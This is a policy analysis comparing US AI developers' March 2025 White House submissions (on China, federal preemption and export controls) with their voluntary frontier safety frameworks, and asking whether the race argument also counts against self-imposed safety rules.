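# AI developers' China-race lobbying and their own safety frameworks: are the two consistent?

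## What are the safety frameworks, and what did the White House ask for in 2025?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the capabilities that would make its models dangerous, says how it will test for them, and commits to safeguards before it continues training or releases a model that has them. These policies cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In March 2025 no American law required developers to have a framework. Each company wrote its own, judged its own compliance, and could change the text on its own.

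That same month, several companies with frameworks sent the White House proposals for national AI policy. Several used the race argument, claiming that slowing American developers gives China an advantage, so whatever slows them should be removed. Some also asked for a federal law to override state AI laws. But a company's own framework can also slow it down, because holding a model back until its safeguards are ready gives every rival time to gain ground, including Chinese ones.

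### How a framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has three core components that are typical of safety frameworks: thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose severe risk; tests to detect when a model reaches them; and safeguards planned in advance. One threshold from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) shows how these components fit together.

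A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and use it. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do that sort of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset this.

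Anthropic's testing starts with a preliminary check of whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through a full assessment. A model qualifies if its gain on automated tests is worth at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. Effective compute combines raw computing power with better algorithms. A model that meets neither condition normally needs no further testing. If it meets either one, Anthropic's staff map the most likely routes to misuse and test for them. They include versions of the model without the safety training that normally makes it refuse, because a real attacker might jailbreak the model or steal it. They also forecast how much the results could improve before the next round of testing.

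Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, included trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public biology benchmark, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

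Anthropic must make the case that the model is far enough below the threshold. If it cannot, it must act as though the model had crossed it, even if nobody has demonstrated the dangerous capability.

Anthropic must then move from the safeguards it calls ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), which it applied to all its models when it issued the policy, to ASL-3. For deployment, it must show through adversarial testing that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently get information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. For security, it must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, and all a thief would need to run it) against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. ASL-3 does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, so Anthropic does not promise at this level to keep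 the weights from a determined foreign government.

If the safeguards are not ready, the policy starts to slow Anthropic down. Anthropic may first use interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If it can't, it has to replace the model with a weaker one or, if the security safeguards are what's lacking, delete the weights. It must also pause training of any model of comparable or greater capability until the security standard is in place. Anthropic expected the harsher steps to be rare. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions and must share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another Anthropic governance body, before going ahead, but they don't need approval from any public authority.

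OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses a scorecard that grades each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI grades the model before and after adding safeguards. It may release a model only if the second grade is medium or below, and may develop it further only if that grade is high or below. A model would rate high for CBRN threats if it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating such a threat. OpenAI called its estimates of these levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

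### Which developers had one by March 2025

People often trace the frameworks to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, signatories without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also promised that, in the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four more companies had joined by March 2025.

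The frameworks of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI grew out of the Seoul commitments, but the other three companies had theirs earlier. Anthropic dates its first version to September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced its first version four days before the Seoul summit opened. For these three, Seoul turned an existing policy into a promise shared with competitors. One of those competitors, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed on the first day. In early 2025, though, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, still listed Zhipu and two other Chinese firms, 01.AI and MiniMax, among the signatories that had not produced one. DeepSeek had not signed the commitments.

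METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in March 2025. The table shows where the seven American developers most relevant to this report stood on 15 March, the deadline for sending the White House recommendations for its AI plan. The last column draws on METR's comparison, which recorded whether each framework set conditions for halting a model's release and for halting its development.

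| Developer | Framework | First published | In force on 15 March 2025 | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Version 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Release and development |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | The original "Beta" | Release and development |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Version 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Release and development |
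| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Early 2025 | First edition | Release and development |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Early 2025 | First edition | Release and development |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Early 2025 | First edition | Release only |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 February 2025, as a draft | The draft | Neither |

METR's comparison records only whether a passage exists, so a vague condition counts as much as a strict one. Even so, xAI's draft differs from the others. It describes thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk, and METR found no condition in it for stopping anything.

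The companies kept revising their frameworks, so it matters which version was in force. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), dated 7 February, describes the rules of the 2023 text as current and says the company plans to publish a revision later in the year. Anthropic introduced version 2.1 of its framework on 31 March, sixteen days after the deadline. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include some provision for updates.

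### What the White House asked for

On 23 January 2025, Donald Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for doing so. He had revoked Joe Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January, the day he took office. He now told officials to review the measures agencies had taken under Biden's order, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

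Two weeks later, on 6 February, the National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) in the Federal Register (90 FR 9088) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The plan was to identify the policies needed to maintain American dominance, and to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". Anyone could respond by 15 March, in at most fifteen pages. The suggested topics included chips, data centres, export controls, safety standards, and "risks, regulation and governance".

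The only burden officials named in the notice was Biden's order, which they blamed for "burdensome government requirements". They did not ask about rules that companies had written for themselves, so readers can't infer much from the mere fact that a developer left its own framework out of its reply. Neither Trump's order nor the notice mentions China. Officials wrote of American leadership and dominance without naming a rival.

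Respondents had a recent reason to do so. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, had released its R1 model with weights anyone could download. R1 performed close to OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, at what looked like a fraction of the cost. The release cast doubt on the assumption that the United States had a comfortable lead. Just Security, a law and policy journal, found concern about China's progress in nearly all the submissions it reviewed.

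In April the White House published the replies, more than 10,000 of them. The official collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* the request, runs to 10,068 after the removal of duplicates and irrelevant messages. (NITRD is the federal programme for networking and computing research whose coordination office handled the exercise.)

### Federal preemption and SB 1047

Some developers used the occasion to ask for federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. They complained about what they called the "state patchwork", many differing state AI laws applying at once.

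Federal law can preempt state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks it higher. Preempting state AI laws requires an act of Congress. Federal agencies can sometimes displace state rules by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. A president can direct the executive branch but cannot strike down a state statute by order. That limit also applied to *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order on state AI laws that Trump signed in December. Asking the White House for preemption in March therefore amounted to asking it to back legislation.

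Congress could preempt state rules by replacing them with a federal standard or by removing them without a replacement. Either way, a company could still hold itself to a stricter policy.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

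The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have taken violators to court. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

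Much of what SB 1047 would have required resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to do: write down the dangers, test for them, and hold back a model whose risks remain too high. But a state official could have enforced the bill's requirements, and a company could not have avoided them by publishing a new version of its own framework.

### The question this raises

A developer that pauses under its own safety framework is showing unilateral restraint, since its rivals have not agreed, and are not obliged, to do the same. A pause under a state law also delays the developer. The race argument could apply to every rule that slows an American developer, including those it sets itself, or only to rules that government sets. If it applies to both, a company that makes the argument has to explain why it keeps its framework. If it applies only to government rules, the company has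 to explain why a month's delay helps China when a statute causes it but not when the company's own policy does.

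## What did each developer ask for, and what part did China play in the request?

OpenAI and Google both asked the White House to support federal preemption, but only OpenAI cited China to justify that request. Meta cited China to argue against export controls on models that anyone can download. Anthropic cited China to argue for more government testing and tighter security, and did not ask for preemption.

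### OpenAI's argument against state laws

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the company's fifteen-page submission on 13 March. He invoked China in support of all five of its proposals, which covered regulation, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. The argument against state AI laws runs as follows:

1. The Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. America still leads, but its lead "is not wide and is narrowing".
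2. Individual states are trying to pass their own industry-wide AI laws, some of which follow the European Union's example.
3. These laws could burden developers with compliance work, and may also reduce the amount and quality of the data available for training.
4. States can enforce the laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
5. The laws would therefore hold back American developers more than their Chinese rivals, and China would gain.

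OpenAI calls this gain "regulatory arbitrage". The term usually describes a company moving its business to wherever the rules are lightest, but a Chinese developer would benefit without moving, because its American rivals would have to follow state laws that no state could easily enforce against it. OpenAI concluded that the federal government should protect American developers from those laws. It repeated the argument in an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, writing that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from a patchwork of them.

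The claim about enforcement is plausible, since a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from DeepSeek. But the size of China's gain depends on how much the laws would slow American developers, and OpenAI didn't estimate that. Lehane wrote only that state laws "could" impose burdens that "may" hinder competitiveness. He was much less cautious about copyright, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies lack fair use (the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission).

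The only figure OpenAI gave on state regulation was that state legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. That count includes bills on any AI-related subject, however likely they were to pass. A few days later, Nguyen (2025), in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, a report for The Verge, put the total at 893, compared with 734 in all of 2024. The bills she described covered topics such as political deception, sexual images made without consent, and the use of AI to run utilities during natural disasters. One encouraged schools to use AI to search their libraries for objectionable content. None of these bills regulates how a developer trains or secures a frontier model.

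Some observers still found the number striking. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told Nguyen that he had never heard of legislators introducing so many bills on one subject so early in a year. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), a commentary sympathetic to OpenAI, also started with the 781 bills and suggested that federal preemption could eliminate them instantly.

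The only state bill OpenAI named was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier. OpenAI had opposed the bill. According to Nguyen, the company told California's legislature that it would hamper the industry's growth and global leadership.

### What OpenAI offered in return

OpenAI presented preemption as part of an exchange in which companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee this work, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models. Officials would learn about new risks and capabilities, test models at secure federal sites, compare American systems with foreign ones, and coordinate technical standards for evaluating and safeguarding frontier models.

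Participating companies would get classified threat intelligence, easier access to government contracts and protection for the information they shared. They would also get "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane described the same arrangement in an interview published in Insurance Journal (2025), in which companies would let the institute review their models and the government could shield them from liability and state rules.

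Lehane did not specify what a company would have to do to qualify. He set no minimum amount of testing and did not say what should happen if a test found a model dangerous. Under OpenAI's plan, a participating developer would be exempt from state rules like SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and would not have to accept a federal equivalent.

It is also unclear how much new cooperation the government would have received. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that most leading developers, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for much the same thing under President Biden.

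OpenAI was inconsistent about which state laws the bargain would cover. It introduced the plan as relief from all 781 bills, but in the details it offered preemption only from rules on frontier model security. Under the narrower wording, a state could still regulate deepfakes.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress, so Meyer's claim that the company did not want federal legislation is true only of binding rules for developers. The footnote drew new attention in December 2025, when Trump was about to sign his order on state AI laws. The National Law Review suggested that OpenAI might already have undermined the order's legal basis.

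Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research centre, told Nguyen that the preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen explained in her own words that OpenAI had proposed no national framework to replace the state laws, and the company did not respond to her request for comment. Ball was not hostile to the administration's approach. He became the main drafter of the AI Action Plan and later joined OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the campaign group Revolving Door Project.

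OpenAI had proposed federal testing and technical standards, but both would have been voluntary for developers, so they don't answer the objection for anyone who thinks some rules should be binding. OpenAI has since argued for a single national regime that incorporates the approach of state frontier safety laws.

In its March 2025 request, OpenAI did not mention its Preparedness Framework. It came closest when it asked for government help with cyber and CBRN risks, two of the four categories the framework grades. OpenAI did not say whether a developer that delays its own model also helps China.

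### Google asked for preemption without relying on China

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also dated 13 March, asked the administration to support federal legislation that would preempt state laws affecting frontier models. It argued that a fragmented regulatory environment "would slow the development of AI" and that frontier AI was properly a federal matter. Both reasons would apply even if the United States had no foreign rival.

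Google warned that America's lead was "not assured" and that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global contest. It said policymakers had paid disproportionate attention to AI's risks and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation does to innovation and national competitiveness. But it named China only in a passage on patents. The number of new American patents granted to Chinese holders had grown by more than 30 per cent in a year. Google feared that foreign companies could use wrongly granted patents to obstruct American developers, so it wanted the patent office to keep a procedure for challenging such patents. Google's own online summary of the submission did not mention China.

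Google made a weaker version of the race argument. It claimed that state laws slow developers and that other countries are competing with America, but it left readers to connect the two claims. It never said that China would gain from a California law.

Google also gave more detail than OpenAI on what should replace the state laws. It wanted a "unified national framework" for frontier models, focused on national security. It asked the Commerce Department and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to create voluntary tests for major risks and write guidelines for "responsible scaling and security protocols". It also asked them to research safety benchmarks and ways to reduce risks, such as protecting models against tampering. Google wanted governments to agree internationally on risk thresholds. Under its proposal, a developer would go through testing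 with its home government, and other countries would accept the results.

Google was asking governments to develop the components of a safety framework, without mentioning that its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, had already published one.

In a passage on foreign regulation, Google also wrote that governments should generally avoid imposing "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. It opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help adversaries get around safeguards, and said developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* took this last point to mean that Google did not want to be liable if someone used a future version of its Gemini model to create a new pathogen.

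Meyer read Google as open to federal regulation, as long as the rules dealt with specific uses of AI and did not hold developers responsible for misuse. But for frontier models, Google mostly proposed voluntary tests and guidelines. Its plan is therefore open to part of the objection to OpenAI's, that Congress would remove binding state rules and developers could decide how far to follow the federal guidance.

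Companies without a frontier model also asked for preemption. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, an account of the filings released on 24 April, Uber and JPMorgan Chase wanted federal law to override inconsistent state rules. Just Security listed the Business Roundtable, which represents American chief executives, among the supporters of preemption. Companies that operate across the country have a commercial reason to prefer one set of rules, which suggests that developers would probably have asked for preemption even without a Chinese rival.

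Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* reported that the lobbying group TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development until the country adopted national standards. States would have to stop regulating before any federal rules existed, as under OpenAI's plan, but TechNet at least tied the end of the moratorium to the adoption of those rules.

### Meta used China against export controls

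Most of Meta's submission was about what it calls open-source AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. According to Platformer, which received the submission from Meta, the company wrote that the United States needed such models to win the race against China. It said export controls on them would let "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" set the standard on which other countries build, and would spread authoritarian values through the world's technology.

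OpenAI had argued that state laws would delay the development of American models. Meta was concerned with who uses finished models, and argued that foreign developers who could not get American weights would build on Chinese ones instead. The possible restriction Meta opposed was also federal, so preempting state law would not have helped.

Platformer noted, as Meta had not, that researchers had used Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, to build applications for the Chinese military. Releasing a model's weights publicly makes the model more influential but also makes it available to China. The release helps the United States only if that influence is worth more than the capability China gains, and the passages Platformer quoted do not address this tradeoff.

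PYMNTS reported Meta's complaint that fragmented state laws would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation. Google gave a similar reason, and PYMNTS did not report that Meta connected its complaint to China. PYMNTS listed requests for preemption from Uber and JPMorgan, but not from Meta. Meta also wanted an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use. Neither account of the submission says that Meta referred to its Frontier AI Framework.

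### Anthropic used China to ask for more government involvement

Anthropic (2025) sent its submission on 6 March, a week before OpenAI and Google. It expected "powerful AI", systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, to arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It argued that the government should treat this technology as a critical national asset, which meant knowing what the models could do and keeping them away from adversaries.

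Anthropic's argument for government testing began with DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic did not think R1 itself had capabilities that threatened national security, but in its early tests the model had answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the person asking had a clearly malicious purpose. Anthropic argued that a later Chinese model might answer such questions as readily and be more capable, so the government needed to be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or domestic. Anthropic gave no figures for its tests of R1, and it was describing a competitor's product. But it also reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development.

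Anthropic wanted the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and have NIST develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies. It went further than OpenAI or Google in proposing obligations for developers. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them. The government would first have to build the capacity to gather that evidence. Testing was the only obligation Anthropic proposed, and it did not ask for officials to be able to stop a release after a bad result.

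Anthropic asked for stricter export controls. It wanted them to cover the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China because existing rules did not restrict it. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's H100 for initial training, but it generates text very efficiently, which matters for newer training methods that rely on a model producing many answers. Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It also suggested lowering the limit on chip orders that many countries could place without review, which was then just under 1,700 H100s, or about $40 million.

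Anthropic's case for laboratory security followed from its case for export controls, because a spy who stole a model's weights would get the benefit of chips that the United States had refused to sell. The company asked for closer cooperation between laboratories and intelligence agencies, new NIST security standards for the computing clusters that train and run models, and government procurement rules that would reward better security.

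OpenAI argued that the United States should stay ahead of China by relieving American developers of the burden of state laws. Anthropic mainly proposed to slow China down by denying it chips and preventing it from stealing model weights. But it also worried that a shortage of electricity would delay American developers. It estimated that American AI would need another 50 gigawatts of power by 2027, and said that without it developers might postpone research or move abroad, which would benefit foreign competitors. It therefore asked federal agencies to speed up permits and to work with state and local governments on reducing permitting burdens.

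That was its only request for relief from state or local rules, and it did not ask for preemption of state AI laws anywhere in the submission. In the final pages, which cover the economic effects of AI and information about developers, it urged the administration to encourage companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models, and to move towards a common standard of disclosure. Google, by contrast, had warned against requiring too much disclosure.

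Anthropic did not name its Responsible Scaling Policy either, even though compulsory testing would have made part of that policy a legal requirement. It mentioned only its "internal testing protocols" and voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.

### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft and Amazon asked mainly for practical support for the industry. According to a summary of its filing that Axios saw, Microsoft asked for faster permits for data centres and energy projects, a stronger electricity grid, worker training and access to data. It also supported NIST and wanted better protection against AI fraud. Amazon, according to PYMNTS, asked for easier approval of nuclear power and transmission lines, more education in AI, and standards that would work across borders. PYMNTS listed no request for preemption and no reference to safety frameworks from either company.

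Microsoft did mention China in its lobbying that month, but Meyer found this in a blog post by the company's president, Brad Smith. The post concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from Biden's last weeks in office that sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American AI chips. Microsoft wanted stronger enforcement of a requirement that the most advanced chips go only to data centres the government had certified as secure. Otherwise, it argued, Chinese companies could rent the chips from small operators in Asia and the Middle East.

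There is no clear evidence that xAI made a submission. None is mentioned by Axios, PYMNTS, Meyer's comparison or a longer round-up, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025). These articles covered only a small part of the NITRD collection, so xAI may still have made one.

The dispute over the Diffusion Rule also shows that wanting to compete with China doesn't by itself determine which export rules a developer supports. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to let more countries buy chips freely, which OpenAI reasoned would keep other countries building on American technology. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on countries in the middle tier because it feared that some of the chips would end up in China. Google thought the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud companies. All four presented their preferences as good for American leadership.

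### How observers reacted

Some commentators thought developers were using China to sell policies they already wanted. Platformer made this charge against OpenAI and Meta, and called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if OpenAI had to pay for training data. Ball, more mildly, told Nguyen that nearly everyone trying to influence policy in Washington sensed that China was a good way to get attention. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, contrasted OpenAI's request for protection from state bills with the many times its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for regulation.

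OpenAI's record supports part of the charge. The company opposed SB 1047 months before DeepSeek released R1, and Lehane described the proposals as derived from, or updates to, an earlier OpenAI policy paper. But OpenAI had already warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would damage America's global leadership, so DeepSeek gave it new evidence for an existing argument. Neither the argument's timing nor OpenAI's interest in it shows whether it is sound.

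Platformer also reported that the developers rarely used the word "safety" in their submissions. It counted one use each by OpenAI and Google and none by Meta, and said Anthropic used the word only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. The count for Google is correct, but OpenAI used the word three times, once in the institute's name and twice in recommendations on international standards and regulation. Anthropic also cited the International AI Safety Report in a footnote.

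A company could have a low count and still discuss dangerous capabilities. Anthropic devoted much of its submission to them, under the heading of national security. Platformer, whose columnist disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, compared this to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. The companies had good reason to choose their words carefully, because Vice President J.D. Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. OpenAI and Google quoted approvingly from the same speech.

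The developers may have left out their safety frameworks for the same reason. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not say in their submissions that all three had policies under which they might have to halt a model's development or release.

The table compares the requests most relevant to regulation and China. The entries for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon follow the press accounts above.

| Developer | Main request | Reason | Use of China | Own framework mentioned? |
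|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption of state rules on frontier model security, for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | State laws burden American developers and weaken America's lead | Central: China gains because states cannot easily enforce their laws against Chinese companies | No |
| Google | Preemption of state laws on frontier models; voluntary federal tests and guidelines | Fragmented rules slow AI development | Named only in the passage on patents; elsewhere "global AI competition" | No, though it requests guidelines on "responsible scaling" |
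| Meta | No export controls on open models; also complains of fragmented state rules | Open models spread American technology; state rules raise costs | Central to the case against export controls; no reported link to state laws | No mention reported |
| Anthropic | Government testing, stricter chip controls and better laboratory security; no request for preemption | The government must understand powerful models and keep them from adversaries | A reason for government to do more on all three | No, though it mentions "internal testing protocols" |
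| Microsoft | Energy, data, skills and support for NIST; no preemption request reported | America must stay at the forefront of AI | In a separate blog post on chip exports | No mention reported |
| Amazon | Energy, skills, government adoption and international standards; no preemption request reported | AI needs a great deal of power, and America must stay competitive | None reported | No mention reported |
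| xAI | No submission found | – | – | – |

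## Does the race argument, as stated, also count against self-imposed rules?

The race argument also counts against self-imposed rules if the objection is to delay, because a month of testing takes a month whether a law or a company's own framework requires it. An objection to the burden of obeying many different laws does not apply to self-imposed rules, because each company has only one framework. OpenAI's March 2025 submission combined the two objections, although they support different policies.

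### Two versions of the argument

The delay version runs as follows:

1. American developers are ahead of Chinese developers, but not by much.
2. American security depends on keeping that lead.
3. Anything that slows American developers, without slowing Chinese developers as much, narrows the lead.
4. Safety steps such as testing a model before release slow American developers and do not slow Chinese ones.
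5. The lead lost is worth more than the safety gained.
6. American developers should therefore not take these steps, and governments should not require them.

None of the five premises depends on who wrote the rule. If they justify opposing a state law that requires a month of tests for biological weapons risks, they also justify opposing a company policy that requires the same tests.

The fifth premise is that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. People who use the race argument seldom state this premise, but their conclusion doesn't follow without it, since a country could reasonably give up a month of its lead to avoid a catastrophe. Abiri (2025), a law professor who opposes the premise, spells it out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". He is writing about governments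 that dismantle regulation, but if a month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk, Anthropic shouldn't spend that month on its own tests either.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that anyone who believes in racing to AGI should avoid slowing down, either by imposing rules or "by voluntarily constraining oneself". They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They usually have the American government in mind as the racer, but if all of a country's developers hold back, the country is constrained whether or not its government told them to.

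The legal-burden version has different premises:

1. American states are adopting many AI laws, and the laws differ.
2. States can enforce these laws, so developers must spend time and money showing that they comply with each one.
3. States cannot easily enforce the same laws against Chinese developers.
4. The laws therefore burden American developers more than Chinese ones.
5. Congress should override them.

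A company could accept all of this and keep its framework, which is a single policy that no state enforces.

But compliance costs are a reason to oppose state laws even without a Chinese rival, as Google's request showed. To make the costs a matter of national security, OpenAI also had to claim that they slow American developers and that China benefits from the delay. Those claims come from the delay version. So the part of OpenAI's argument that involves China is the part that applies to its own framework.

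OpenAI's wording partly avoids this problem. Lehane objected to "overly burdensome" state laws, which implies that some burden would be acceptable, though he did not say how much. He also listed among OpenAI's principles that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they don't. That principle fits the legal-burden version of the argument well but is hard to reconcile with the delay version, because following standards also takes time.

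### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose several American developers are level with each other and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. A safety step takes one month, and Chinese developers continue at the same pace.

| Who takes the step | American lead over China | Careful developers' position against American rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months | Level |
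| Every developer, because a law requires it | 5 months | Level |
| One developer, under its own framework | 6 months | One month behind |
| Every developer, under their own frameworks | 5 months | Level |

If one developer pauses alone, it falls a month behind its American rivals, but they preserve the national lead. If all of them pause, the lead falls to five months, whether or not the pause is voluntary.

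The delay version therefore gives no reason to object to a framework that only one of these developers follows, but it counts in full against frameworks that they all follow. The Seoul commitments were an attempt to get many developers to hold back in the same circumstances. By March 2025, six of the seven American developers compared earlier had written conditions for halting a release. Their conditions differed, and their models would not all meet them at the same time, so the effect on the national lead would be between that of one developer pausing and that of all of them pausing. But a developer that encourages its rivals to adopt similar safeguards is asking for the outcome that the delay version counts against.

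When one developer pauses alone to take a safety step, America keeps its six-month lead only because the other developers skipped that step. If the step was worth taking, the country's most advanced models have not been made safe.

The example assumes that the developers start level. The national lead is the gap between the date when the first American developer reaches a given capability and the date when the first Chinese developer does. A pause reduces it only if it postpones the American date. If the careful developor had been two weeks ahead of its nearest American rival, its one-month pause would shorten the national lead by two weeks, because the rival would then arrive first. The delay version therefore counts more heavily against a framework when the company that follows it is well ahead of its American rivals.

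Chinese developers might also slow down when American ones do. Abiri argues that advances spread quickly because developers publish models openly and researchers change employers. If a month's delay in America also delayed Chinese developers by two weeks, the American lead would shrink by only two weeks. This would be true whether the delay came from a law or from frameworks that every American developer followed.

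Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. They give each country 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. If China races, the United States gets 0 instead of 2 by holding back, whether its developers are obeying a law or following their own frameworks.

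A law makes more difference if the two players are American developers, because it can bind both. Each can then get 3 points, whereas a developer that holds back under its own framework gets 0 if its rival races. So a company that already intends to be careful has a commercial reason to want a law that makes its American rivals equally careful.

### Differences between a law and a framework

The most obvious difference between state laws and frameworks is the number of rules a developer has to follow. Oliver Roberts, the lawyer who wrote Bloomberg Government's commentary, warned that companies could face 50 different sets of safety standards, reporting requirements and reporting agencies. If each state's version of the one-month step added two days of paperwork, fifteen states would add another month, while a framework would add no state paperwork. This is a good reason to treat the two differently.

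But a single federal law would add only two days, so the complaint about a patchwork supports having one federal rule as much as it supports having none. Roberts accepted that Congress could choose either. Choosing between them requires a separate argument about whether the rule is worth having.

Hedger (2025), policy director of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, cited the patchwork of state privacy laws as a reason for more federal law. He proposed a national privacy statute that would replace the state laws and give people the right to see and delete their data. Federal agencies and state attorneys general would enforce it. For AI, he preferred to rely on existing law.

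Roberts also warned that California could effectively set AI policy for the whole country because so many leading developers are based there. If he is right, developers would mainly have to follow California's rules, and the number of different sets of state rules would matter less. His objection here is to how much power California has, and a federal standard would address that too.

Companies can also revise their own rules faster than legislators can. Suppose developers use the one-month step on one model and find that it provides no useful information. A company can drop its own rule immediately, having wasted only that month. If the step is required by law and legislators take two more models to repeal it, three months are wasted. The R Street Institute relied on this sort of reasoning in its submission to the White House, which recommended standards that companies and others negotiate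 and keep updating in place of rigid regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports regulation, but he wrote in September 2026 that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A company's freedom to revise its own framework is an advantage when a test is useless. When the test is useful, the company still spends a month on it. The company could drop useful tests whenever a rival got close, but then its framework would avoid reducing America's lead only because it had stopped restraining the company. The need for revision supports a law that officials can update quickly, such as one that leaves the details of testing to technical standards or expires unless legislators renew it. China already regulates AI in roughly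 this way, according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. Officials there issue narrow rules quickly and let companies and researchers help work out the details.

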